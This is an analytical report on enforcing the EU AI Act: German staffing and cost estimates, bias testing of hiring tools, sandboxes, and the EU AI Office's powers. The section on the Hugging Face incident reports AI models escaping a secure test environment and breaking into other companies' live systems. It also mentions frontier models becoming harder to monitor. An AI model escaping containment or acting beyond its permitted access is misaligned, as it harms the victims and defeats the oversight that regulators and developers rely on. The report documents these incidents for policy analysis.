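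The states did not want to supervise AI in products, and in its opinion of March 2026 the Bundesrat asked the federal government to give this work to the Network Agency, to keep the states' expenses as low as possible. The government refused because it thinks nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the machine or medical device it is part of. That is a fair argument about quality, but it means that product inspectors in 16 states have to learn about AI, and according to the same paper, some of them do not have the expertise yet.

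The Bundesrat also considered the government's estimates unreliable. The government had surveyed the states in October 2025 and January 2026, and the Bundesrat said the deadlines were too short for a valid estimate. In particular, it said the estimated one-off costs of €28,000 for all the states together did not reflect reality. That averages €1,750 per state to set up AI supervision.

A more serious problem is that the estimate seems to leave out the work of supervising AI used by the states' own schools, universities and police. The government mentions only the product authorities when it explains the 172.1 posts, and the cost table has a line for the states' media regulators but none for this task. The Bundesrat said the task first appeared in the 2026 bill and asked the government to show its costs separately. So Germany took the supervision of state bodies away from the Network Agency,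 cut the agency's staff by two thirds and apparently did not work out how many people the states would need to take over the work.

The Bundesrat wanted at least twelve months to prepare for this task, because the states first had to choose authorities, find staff and change their own laws and budgets. The committee that revised the bill did not adopt the delay, so the duty began with the rest of the law in July 2026. The lack of preparation time matters less because the high-risk rules start later, so the states do not yet have much to supervise.

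### How solid are the estimates?

The government warns against reading too much into these figures, although they look very precise. In most lines of the cost table, the number of cases per year is "1". The bill explains that the federal authorities found it hard to estimate their work because they had no comparable earlier procedures. It adds that cases differ so much that describing a typical one would give a false impression of accuracy. None of the market surveillance figures is therefore based on a number of AI systems and the hours needed for each.

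The Network Agency, or the ministry, seems to have started with posts and converted them into minutes. Dividing each of the agency's nine figures by 96,000 minutes per post gives a number with no more than two decimal places, such as 17.80 for market surveillance, 5.76 for complaints and 1.66 for fines. BaFin's and the states' figures do not have this pattern. This fits the idea that the agency had to stay under a ceiling, and it is a good reason not to compare the authorities' figures too closely.

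The government's estimate covers only costs that arise from decisions in the German law, such as naming an authority. It excludes costs that follow directly from the AI Act, including many of those for sandboxes. The AI Act as a whole will therefore cost German authorities more than €49 million a year.

However, the estimate covers only additional need. The Network Agency already has lawyers, inspectors and IT staff, and it can move some of them to AI supervision. The government also wants the authorities to automate their own procedures with AI where this is safe and worthwhile, and it expects some efficiency gains in the medium term. AI agents are improving quickly at office work, so automation could help a great deal with sorting complaints and checking documents. The authorities would still need officials who can decide what to test and defend the result in court.

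The National Regulatory Control Council, an independent body that checks the cost estimates in German bills, accepted the calculation as comprehensible and methodologically sound. It added that the authorities' estimates were especially uncertain in this case and asked the Federal Statistical Office to measure the real costs soon. The council did not check whether 43 posts are enough to enforce the Act, which isn't its job. Its written opinion lists the Network Agency's one-off IT costs as about €5.5 million, but the bill lists €3 million.

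The council also recommended a review of how Germany organises market surveillance and data protection, because it saw a risk of fragmented supervision and duplicated structures. The Bundesrat favoured central supervision for the whole country, perhaps under a treaty between the federal government and the states, partly because of the shortage of specialists. The government promised to examine such a treaty, but the committee's amendments did not include it.

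### Are the posts funded?

In the bill, the government left funding for the estimated need to the annual budget. The Network Agency's posts were to come from the budget of the ministry responsible, and the money from the digital ministry's budget. Other federal bodies were to cover their needs within their own ministries' budgets. This wording suggests that ministries would have to give up existing posts to create at least some of the new ones.

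The cost table lists 2.5 posts for the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency's work with the AI supervisors, but the bill does not include the agency among the bodies with extra budget needs. It is one of the few authorities in the table that deal mainly with the kind of discrimination a rejected job applicant would complain about.

The Bundestag's digital committee then added to the authorities' work when it revised the bill in June 2026 (*Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026). The Network Agency now also has to keep a non-public register of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure. The coordination centre, with its four planned posts, has to prepare training and testing recommendations for other authorities where they need them, and to help the authorities that supervise machinery. On costs, the committee noted only that it had not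 discussed them.

The committee asked the agency to develop indicators of how efficient, effective and practical its advisory services are. The government must also review those services regularly "within the available budget funds". The resolution contains no similar requirement for inspections or fines. If money stays short, managers will have a reason to assign staff to advice first, because parliament will be looking at the results.

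*Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026), published in the specialist news service Tagesspiegel Background on 26 August, reported that the government planned no further posts for the Network Agency's work on digital services and platforms. The gap between the agency's staff and its calculated need had become huge. The agency has been the main German supervisor under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, since 2024. In 2026 it took on the AI Act and the Data Act, which governs access to data, and rules on political advertising were about to follow. An official who works on AI may therefore have to help with online platforms.

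Even with "no further posts", the agency may already have staff working on AI, and the budget changed after the article appeared. In November 2026 the budget committee approved €1.52 billion for the digital ministry in 2027, €72 million more than the government had proposed, according to the Bundestag's *Haushalt 2027* (2026). The Network Agency's whole AI budget of €13.5 million would be less than 1% of the ministry's total. Germany could therefore easily afford the posts if the government and parliament gave them priority, but these totals don't show whether any of the extra money pays for supervisors.

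When the government wrote the bill, the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, so it planned for the full team from that year. The omnibus has since moved the main date to December 2027. If the agency gets its posts in the 2027 budget, it will have most of a year to recruit and train people before the rules apply, but if it has to wait for the 2028 budget, the rules will already apply by the time it gets them.

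### Why headcounts mislead

Funded posts can stay empty, especially when seven federal bodies and 16 states are all looking for the same scarce specialists. A budget that lists 43 posts does not show how many are filled. The more important figure is the number of people actually working on AI, which the bill could not include because it was written before the law took effect.

The German figures also group staff by civil service grade, not profession, so they don't show how many can examine an AI system. A lawyer and a machine learning engineer with similar degrees would both appear in the highest grade. About 30 of the Network Agency's 43 posts are in that grade, but those could be 25 lawyers and five engineers or the reverse.

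Staff counts can also mislead when a post is made up of small shares of several people's time. The states' 172 posts for product supervision average fewer than eleven for each of the 16 states. The Bundesrat counted twelve EU product laws whose authorities take on AI under the bill, so an even split would leave less than one post per law in each state. In practice, inspectors who mainly check other things will do much of this work in a few hours a week. Ten inspectors who each spend a tenth of their time on AI count as one post, but they are unlikely to know as much about AI as one person who works on it full time.

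This problem is worse in small countries. Germany's estimate works out at roughly four posts per million inhabitants. At that ratio Malta, with a little over half a million people, would have about two posts for all its work under the Act, and two people can't cover the seven subjects listed in Article 70. A small country has fewer companies to inspect but needs about the same range of knowledge to inspect each one, so it needs more staff per inhabitant than Germany, or outside help.

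The ratio should not be used as a standard for larger countries either. The German total includes staff for cooperation among the states and leaves out part of the work. A country with a simpler structure could need fewer people in total and still have more who examine AI systems.

### Reports on resources

Such problems should show up in the reports on resources that Article 70 requires governments to send to the Commission. But the first reports were due in August 2025, too early to be much use, because about half of the governments had no authority whose staff they could assess.

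Germany, for example, could have reported little in that round, because it surveyed the states about their needs only after the deadline. A report sent on time could have included plans, perhaps even the 99.7 posts in the early draft, but not the state figures that make up two thirds of the later estimate.

The second reports, due on 2 August 2027, should be more informative, because by then governments will have budgets and staff to describe. But they may stay unpublished, in which case people outside government will still depend largely on national documents such as the German bill.

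Germany has added two evaluations of its own, and the government must report to parliament on both. The original plan was for one evaluation within three years, but the Bundestag's committee wrote two into the law. The first is due within 18 months, by late January 2028. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will have applied for less than two months by then, so there will be very little evidence of whether the authorities can cope with their main task.

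The second evaluation is due by July 2029. It must take into account the authorities' own views of their money, technical equipment and staff, along with the views of companies, consumer organisations, trade unions and employers. This is the better of the two checks, but it must also consider whether enforcement has been friendly to innovation and light on bureaucracy, and an authority that has carried out few inspections could do well on both measures.

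## Can the national authorities examine an AI system technically?

A small team with ordinary computers could test a tool that ranks job applicants if the team can use the tool and get enough applicants' records. So far, few national authorities have shown that they have such a team, and the German government expects its own officials to need outside help.

### What an examination involves

Suppose an authority investigates the complaint that the hiring tool marks down career breaks and so disadvantages women. The investigation has four steps, which require people with somewhat different skills.

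| Step | Skills | Equipment and access |
|---|---|---|
| Read the technical documentation | Machine learning, equality law | Secure file storage |
| Obtain data and logs | Data engineering, data protection law | A secure server; records from the provider and from employers |
| Test the tool | Statistics, design of experiments | An ordinary computer; an account or other working access to the tool |
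| Inspect the source code | Software engineering, machine learning | An isolated computer; a request that meets the conditions of Article 74 |

The examiner can start with the documentation, which the provider has to write anyway. It should describe the training data, the groups for which the company measured errors, and the information the tool takes from an application. A lawyer can check that these passages exist, but it takes someone who has built such models to notice that the company tested for bias against women in general but not against people with career breaks.

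The data sets that the authority can demand under Article 74 show how the company built the tool, but not how the tool ranked last month's applicants. To check the rankings, the examiner needs the logs, the automatic records of what the tool did, and employers may hold many of them. The Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If an authority takes a year to open a case, the relevant logs may be gone.

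The authority can also test the tool without telling the company. Article 74, as published by the European Commission, lets it remotely use two powers from the 2019 market surveillance regulation. It may carry out unannounced inspections, and it may acquire samples, under a cover identity if necessary, and reverse-engineer them. If the software is sold by subscription, an official could presumably pose as an employer, open an account and upload invented job applications.

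Article 74 makes source code the last resort, which makes technical sense because an examiner will usually learn more by testing how the tool behaves than by reading its code. The code shows how the company trained the model and how the software processes an application, but the effect of a career break on the ranking depends mostly on the trained model's parameters, which can run to millions of numbers or more. The paragraph on source code doesn't mention parameters, so a company could argue that it doesn't have to hand them over. If the tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, the provider may not have the parameters.

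### How many applicants does a test need?

The obvious test is to compare how often the tool selects men and women. Suppose it puts 20% of the men and 15% of the women on the shortlist. In a small sample, a gap of this size could easily be chance, so the examiner has to work out how many applicants to look at. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

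Here n is the number of applicants in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, at which the test gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no real difference. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means that the test detects a real difference of this size in 80% of cases. With these numbers:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900

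The authority therefore needs records of about 1,800 applicants. An employer with 300 applicants a year would take six years to collect that many, and if it keeps its logs for only six months, it will have records of about 150 applicants. The authority has to combine records from a dozen or more employers, or get them from the provider if the provider stores them centrally.

Detecting a smaller gap, or comparing groups of unequal size, takes even more data. If the gap is 20% to 17.5%, the examiner needs about 3,800 applicants per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample required. If the examiner compares people with and without career breaks, and only one applicant in ten has had a break, detecting the original gap takes about 4,600 applicants in total. Someone also has to find the breaks in the CVs, since an employer is unlikely to have recorded them separately.

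Combining data from several employers creates another problem. If women apply more often for jobs with many applicants per place, the tool will select a smaller share of women than men overall, even if it treats them equally for each job. The examiner has to compare people who applied for the same job and then combine the results. This is routine for a statistician, but anyone else could easily get it wrong.

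A much cheaper test needs no real applicants. The examiner prepares 200 applications and submits each one twice, once with a career break and once without, keeping everything else the same. If the break lowers the selection rate from 20% to 15%, about ten of the 200 will drop off the shortlist. If ten drop off and none is added, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result only about once in 500 tests.

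This test shows whether the tool penalises career breaks in those applications. It doesn't show how real women fare, and it will miss a penalty for anything the examiner didn't change, such as part-time work. An authority with few staff should probably still start with it, because two people could run it within days, and a clear result would help justify a demand for thousands of applicants' records.

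### No agreed yardstick

Even if the authority confirms a gap of 20% to 15%, it has to decide whether the gap breaches the AI Act. The Act requires providers to guard against discriminatory bias in their data, but it sets no maximum difference between groups. Harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to turn such general duties into technical specifications. If a provider follows these standards, the authority has to presume that the tool complies with the duties they cover, unless the authority can show otherwise.

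The standards are late. They were still awaiting approval in June 2026, according to *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation. A month later, *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, still listed Commission guidelines on parts of the high-risk rules, including risk and quality management, as forthcoming.

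Without a standard, the authority has to choose a measure of fairness and defend it. It may compare the rates at which the tool selects men and women, while the company compares how often the tool rejects well-qualified men and well-qualified women. A tool can pass one test and fail the other, so authorities in two countries could reach opposite conclusions about the same product. Neither can safely invest in test software until it knows what the software should measure.

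Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. A tool that selects 20% of one group and 15% of another would fail, because 15% is only three quarters of 20%. The rule is crude and produces many false alarms when there are few applicants, but an inspector can apply it in a minute and a company can check its tool against it before launch.

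The nearest thing the EU has so far is a set of 16 guides that AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, published in December 2025. The law firm ECIJA's *AESIA publishes 16 guidelines for implementing the European AI Regulation* (2025) divides them into introductory, technical and self-assessment guides. They cover subjects such as risk management and data governance. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025) stressed that they are not binding and do not replace the future standards, and AESIA (2025) said it would update them as standards and Commission guidance develop. An examiner could use them as a checklist, but a company would not break any rule merely by ignoring them.

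The late standards probably make cases slower and riskier, but not impossible. Following a standard is voluntary, so authorities have to be able to apply the Act itself anyway. Courts have also judged statistical evidence of indirect discrimination for decades under EU equality law. Until there is a standard, the company can't rely on the presumption that its tool complies, so it has to justify its own choice of tests, which a good statistician at the authority could challenge.

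### Skills and pay

The German government wrote in its March 2026 bill to implement the AI Act that the Act's general AI requirements can't be understood in practice without outside specialists. The government had some reason to stress this gap, since it was justifying spending on those specialists. But it was also presenting its chosen supervisor to parliament, so it had at least as much reason to make the agency look ready. The bill adds that the field is changing fast and is wide, because AI can be part of products covered by 20 different EU laws, and that each sector needs its own AI expertise.

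Fetic (2026), from the nonprofit appliedAI Institute for Europe, similarly told the Bundestag in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* that public administration as a whole has a growing shortage of staff and currently lacks AI expertise. Fetic asked for clear job profiles and qualification requirements for the new posts, and said the profiles should cover fundamental rights as well as technology, above all for police, migration and court systems. That is sensible, because an engineer who can measure a system's error rate may not know which errors are unlawful.

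On paper, the AI Act is ahead of other laws in requiring staff expertise. *Creating Cybersecurity Regulatory Mechanisms, as Seen Through EU and US Law* (Ludvigsen, 2025) criticised the lack of legal requirements for staff skills at the EU's cybersecurity agency and the US Federal Trade Commission, and recommended Article 70 of the AI Act as a model. Article 70 lists what staff must know, but it includes no test of whether they know it.

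Equipment looks like a smaller problem than people. In the German bill, the federal states expect to spend €13.2 million a year on non-staff costs of market surveillance, which the government attributes to the technical equipment product inspectors need. ZITiS, the IT office for security authorities, would get a one-off €850,000 for items such as powerful workstations and analysis software. Examining a hiring tool requires far less than that. The government also wrote that market surveillance authorities must have test software or test laboratories, but the market surveillance part of its cost estimate for the Federal Network Agency lists only an IT system, training and networking.

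Pay limits whom the authorities can hire. The bill puts the cost of an hour's work in the highest civil service grade at €67.60, or €108,160 a year for a full-time post. It uses the same rate for specialists in the coordination centre and staff at the data protection commissioner's office, so it seems to include no supplement for engineers. These figures are the cost to the state, and the official's salary is lower. An ordinary German company probably pays a data scientist a broadly similar amount, but leading AI companies pay experienced engineers several times as much. The authorities should therefore be able to recruit someone who can test a hiring tool, especially as they offer secure jobs. Attracting people who can evaluate the most advanced models will be much harder.

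### Technical teams in France and the Netherlands

France started early with PEReN, its centre of expertise for digital regulation. This government team of data scientists and developers works for ministries and independent regulators. PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2023* lists algorithm audits, data analysis and writing source code among its skills, and describes 2023 as the end of its start-up phase. The Ministère de la Culture put the team at about twenty experts when it presented the 2021 report. PEReN needs legal permission for some of its tests, and in August 2025 the French government issued a decree setting out how it may automatically collect publicly accessible data for experiments and research.

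CNIL, the French data protection authority, has its own AI department. In June 2025 it started a project with PEReN, ANSSI (the national cybersecurity agency) and a cybersecurity research programme to build software for auditing the privacy of AI models (CNIL, *PANAME*, 2025). The software tests whether personal data can be extracted from a model and whether people in its training data can be re-identified. A company that wants to treat its model as free of personal data, and so outside the GDPR, will often have to show that the model resists such attacks. By March 2026 the partners were looking for outside organisations to test the software (CNIL, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)*, 2026).

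CNIL has also published Genmod, a tool that traces the lineage of open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and release again. The latest version, which CNIL's *AI* (2026) described in August, updates its data automatically. If a company had adapted one of these models for a hiring tool, an examiner could use Genmod to find out which earlier models the adapted one came from.

These projects are evidence of technical skill. CNIL may soon need that skill to examine hiring tools, because Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches* lists employment among the fields where CNIL is expected to supervise high-risk AI. Recruitment is already one of CNIL's three priority themes for 2026, which together account for about 20% of its inspections, according to DPO Consulting's blog post *CNIL 2026 Priorities* (2026). But neither tool measures whether a system treats women's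 applications worse than men's. CNIL would have to design that test separately, and its annual report described its resources as limited relative to its growing workload (MLex's *High-risk AI regulation is priority this year, CNIL says in annual report* (2026)).

The Dutch data protection authority has had a unit that coordinates the supervision of algorithms since 2023. In August 2026, CNIL announced that the Dutch authority, with CNIL's cooperation, had fined Uber €824,990,000 for taking automated decisions about individual drivers. The case shows that a national authority can act against a large company over an algorithm that affects people's work. It is weaker evidence of technical skill, because investigators can often establish from a company's records and procedures whether a human took part in a decision. To prove that a ranking tool disadvantages women, they would need to measure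 its results.

### Sandboxes as practice

Regulatory sandboxes, the supervised trials that every country must offer by August 2027, let authorities practise examining AI systems before the main high-risk rules apply. The company and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority writes an exit report. Companies take part voluntarily, so they have good reason to supply documents and answer questions. An authority that can't examine a system in a sandbox is unlikely to manage it when a company resists.

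*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) cites a count by the law professor Deirdre Ahern of member states' progress as of August 2025. One had a sandbox in operation, five were setting one up, four intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. These figures add up to 26, so one country is missing. Marcelin added that the Commission had not yet adopted detailed rules for sandboxes, so governments had to design sandboxes and recruit and train staff without knowing exactly what the rules would require.

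The only AI regulatory sandbox in operation was Spain's, and it is the most complete trial run of an examination in any member state so far. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation received 44 applications. The sandbox admitted 12 high-risk systems in 2025, and 11 had completed the programme when it closed in June 2026. Participants first received training and advice on their duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally had them checked for compliance with the AI Act.

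It is hard to tell how much of the work the supervisors could have done alone. A group of outside experts appointed by the ministry advised the participants as they adapted their systems. AESIA, the data protection agency, the central bank and the aviation safety agency were also involved. The ministry announced that 11 systems had finished, but it did not say how many had problems at the final check or what those problems were. The 16 guides are useful and suggest that Spanish officials can explain the requirements, but they are weaker evidence that officials can catch a provider who has not met them.

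Germany's simulation of a regulatory sandbox included no technical testing. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), the federal data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse ran it with two medical device companies for about five months in 2025. Both products were at an early stage, and the companies had no test data they could lawfully use, according to the final report, Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026). The participants worked mainly on how the AI Act overlaps with medical device law and the GDPR. One result was a detailed roadmap for meeting the AI Act and medical device rules together, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026).

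The final report defends this emphasis, arguing that sandboxes exist mainly to settle legal questions that matter to many companies, and that companies want guidance on the rules above all. Companies may well need that guidance, but providing it gives examiners little practice in examining systems. The report also calls technical AI expertise "essential" for the staff who run a sandbox, and it recommends checking that test data exist before admitting a project. The real German sandbox could easily turn out like the simulation, because its budget covers regulatory advice but not computers or data. Fetic asked for enough money to test systems in simulated or real conditions, partly because this would give companies a better reason to apply.

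Companies may need a reason to join a regulatory sandbox. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that the authority can't relax the rules for participants, and that taking part creates no presumption that the finished product complies. Following a harmonised standard does create that presumption, so companies may prefer that route once the standards exist. They may also hesitate to show trade secrets to their future supervisor. Confidentiality was also a particular concern for the companies in the German simulation. If few companies apply, officials will get little practice, however good the sandbox is.

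Ahern also warns that companies could pick the country with the most lenient sandbox, especially if national authorities interpret the Act differently. Financial regulators have run sandboxes since 2016, but Ahern found little empirical research on their effects, so it is uncertain how well they work in general. Some studies link them to more venture investment in financial technology, which suggests that investors like them, but this isn't evidence that regulators became better at examining products.

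Authorities will get more practice through sandboxes, though some of it will come late. AESIA plans new calls for participants under a Spanish bill that would also let other supervisors set up sandboxes in their own sectors. The AI Office may open an EU-wide sandbox, which CMS expects to run from 2028, when the rules for hiring tools will already apply.

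## Can the EU's AI Office supervise the most advanced models?

The AI Office has far fewer companies to watch than the national authorities, because a few dozen firms make most general-purpose models. In its first four months with enforcement powers, it has sent questions to more than 30 of these firms. There is no public sign that it has yet forced a company to open a model for testing, ordered changes to a model or fined anyone.

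### From a request to a recall

*EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), an overview by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists the powers the office gained on 2 August 2026, which range from requesting documents to imposing fines. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are.

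| Step | Article | What the office can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | More than 30 companies in August, then further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test a model or appoint experts to test it, and demand the access they need, including source code | None |
| Measures | 93 | Tell the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
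| Fine | 101 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |

The office doesn't always have to go through every enforcement step. Refusing to answer a request or giving a misleading answer is itself an offence, so the office could fine a company without testing a model. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

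The office can test a model only after consulting the board of member states. It must also either have found the company's answers insufficient to establish whether it complies, or want to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. It can then ask for access through the interface that paying customers use or through "further appropriate technical means". The second option is important because customers see the model with its safeguards switched on, and an examiner who wants to know what it could do without them needs a different version.

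Under Article 93, the office can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about it. An office that can't evaluate a model well therefore can't properly use this power, which is one of its most useful. The article sets no such condition for restricting or recalling a model, but a company that lost access to the EU market would surely go to court, and the judges would want to see the evidence.

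Before ordering anything, the office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. I expect few cases to go further, because settling this way saves both sides years of litigation.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's production systems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

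The AI Office learned of the incidents from the companies. Commission officials said on 31 July that both providers had informed them privately before going public (Foo, 2026, for Reuters). Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. It is unclear whether this duty applied, because the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and a break-in at a software platform doesn't obviously fit.

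A larger office would probably not have found out any sooner, because the tests ran on the companies' own computers, which no supervisor monitors. The office depends on reports from companies, their victims and their employees. It now has a whistleblower tool for industry workers, and the Commission can interview company staff during an investigation, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

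### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, explains that duties such as technical documentation, adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity apply only to models on the EU market. On this reading, a model that escapes during internal testing, and that the company may never release, could fall outside all of them.

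*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The New York Times also described the breach as a murky area for enforcement. There are at least three arguments for applying the Act anyway.

One argument relies on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models, as well as from their sale and use. That word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the duty covers how a company developed a model it later sold, but not a model it never sells.

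Another argument is that the exemption for models not yet on the market would not cover Sol, one of the two escaped models, if customers in the EU could already use it when the test took place. Stan describes Sol as OpenAI's flagship. But the Commission would not comment on which model versions are available in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

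The weakest argument is that the Act's exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's systems were real. In the Act, such a test refers to a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, whereas OpenAI had set up a closed test, which the models left.

Even if the escaped models are exempt, OpenAI and Anthropic still have duties for their other models on the EU market. The office therefore has a good basis for asking how the companies assess risks and secure their systems in general, but a much weaker one for fining OpenAI over the break-in itself. Stan reported that the Commission can evaluate models before their release, but the definition makes this doubtful for a model that a company keeps to itself.

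Some US states have gone a little further. An Illinois law lists development among the activities that trigger its rules, according to Huxiu. The main disclosure duties in Illinois and California still begin at deployment, but risk assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits cover some of what happens before then.

### What the office did next

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes supervision before these requests as very cooperative.

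The AI Office sent its information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, asking about safety, security and how they train their models, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests were more a survey of the industry than an investigation of one incident. This was a sensible first step because the office needed to know which companies had done the basic paperwork.

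The Commission then took a firmer tone on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

By mid-October the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific requests after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If the office also finds their formal answers insufficient, it will have grounds to test the models under Article 92.

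In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This last question is the most demanding because only someone who knows how to monitor a model can judge the answer.

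On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open that month, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

More than four months after the break-in, the office was still working out what had happened. It had no enforcement powers for the first few days, and its procedure has to stand up in court. But OpenAI published its own account on 26 August, which gave the office something to check. Huxiu reports that safety experts found the OpenAI team had noticed unusual communications during testing in May and let training continue. If that is right, much of the best evidence is in logs and internal messages from before the incident, and the office needs people who know which ones to ask for.

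### 36, 40 or 140 people?

News reports give very different numbers for the office's staff, mainly because they count different groups. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in a parliamentary answer that the whole AI Office had more than 140 people in 2026. Pisonero Hernández reported the answer in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, before the new powers took effect. Many of the 140 do no supervisory work, because the office also promotes AI research and the use of AI in industry.

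Virkkunen said the AI safety unit, which deals with the most capable models, had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan counted 36 people in late July in the unit that would use the new powers, and the New York Times reported about 40 in the safety unit in September. These are probably counts of the same unit at different times or with different rules on whom to include, so the difference between 36 and 40 is poor evidence of growth.

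Either way, the unit is about the size of the 43-post AI team planned for Germany's Federal Network Agency.

The office has grown much more slowly than the Commission intended. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would have more than 140 staff when it started work that June (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). Some months later Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted only about 85, of whom about 30 were working on the Act. By September 2025 the office had more than 125 people and planned to hire 35 more by the end of the year (Transformer, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*). It took roughly two years to reach the size planned for its first day, while the models it supervises became far more capable.

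In July 2026 the Commission was adding 38 people to the office to monitor AI companies, according to ABC News. If all of them joined the safety unit, it would double in size. The New York Times figure from two months later suggests they had not yet started or had gone to other units.

Eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts want a much larger increase. In an open letter, they asked the Commission for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, more than four times the current 36, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech industry site. The office's total of 140 also includes staff outside enforcement. AI Founders expects a team of 36 to act selectively and mainly on complaints, and thinks systematic checks would become realistic at about half the requested size. Voss had asked for over 200 people to implement the rules by 2025.

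### Why hiring is slow

The office has had trouble filling its most important technical posts. More than 100 days after it was set up, it had neither a head of the AI safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* (2024). Applications for the adviser's post closed in December 2024, but Transformer found both posts still vacant in September 2025. Mätzler says the office has since appointed an adviser to support model testing.

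The AI Office struggles to hire partly because of pay. It advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. The office also recruits only EU citizens, faces political pressure to balance nationalities and takes months to make an offer, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that the delays were concerning, given the legal deadlines.

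The office has still attracted some people an AI company would be glad to hire. Transformer names one recruit from Google, one from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and one from Britain's AI Security Institute. But in 2025 at least two people left the AI Office for the British institute. The unit has about 40 people, so losing two or three specialists in the same field could stop a line of testing.

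Supervision requires money for computing as well as salaries. If the office tests a model through the company's own interface, the model runs on the company's computers and the office needs little hardware. Costs rise quickly when examiners want to run a model themselves, or repeat a long task with an AI agent hundreds of times to see how often it does something dangerous. Article 92 does not specify who pays for that computing. It allows the Commission to appoint independent experts, which would help with skills the office cannot hire.

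### More systems under the omnibus

The office's work also grew just before its powers began. The Commission originally proposed, in a text circulated by the Council of the EU, to centralise oversight of "a large number of AI systems" in the office. The final omnibus narrowed this proposal with several exceptions but kept the main idea. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the office's larger enforcement role among the changes companies should prioritise.

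The dividing line is easier to see with examples:

| AI system | Main supervisor |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own model | AI Office |
| An AI assistant that is part of a very large online platform | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that OpenAI builds on its own model | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that another company builds on OpenAI's model | National authority |
| A medical device that contains its maker's own general-purpose model | National authority |

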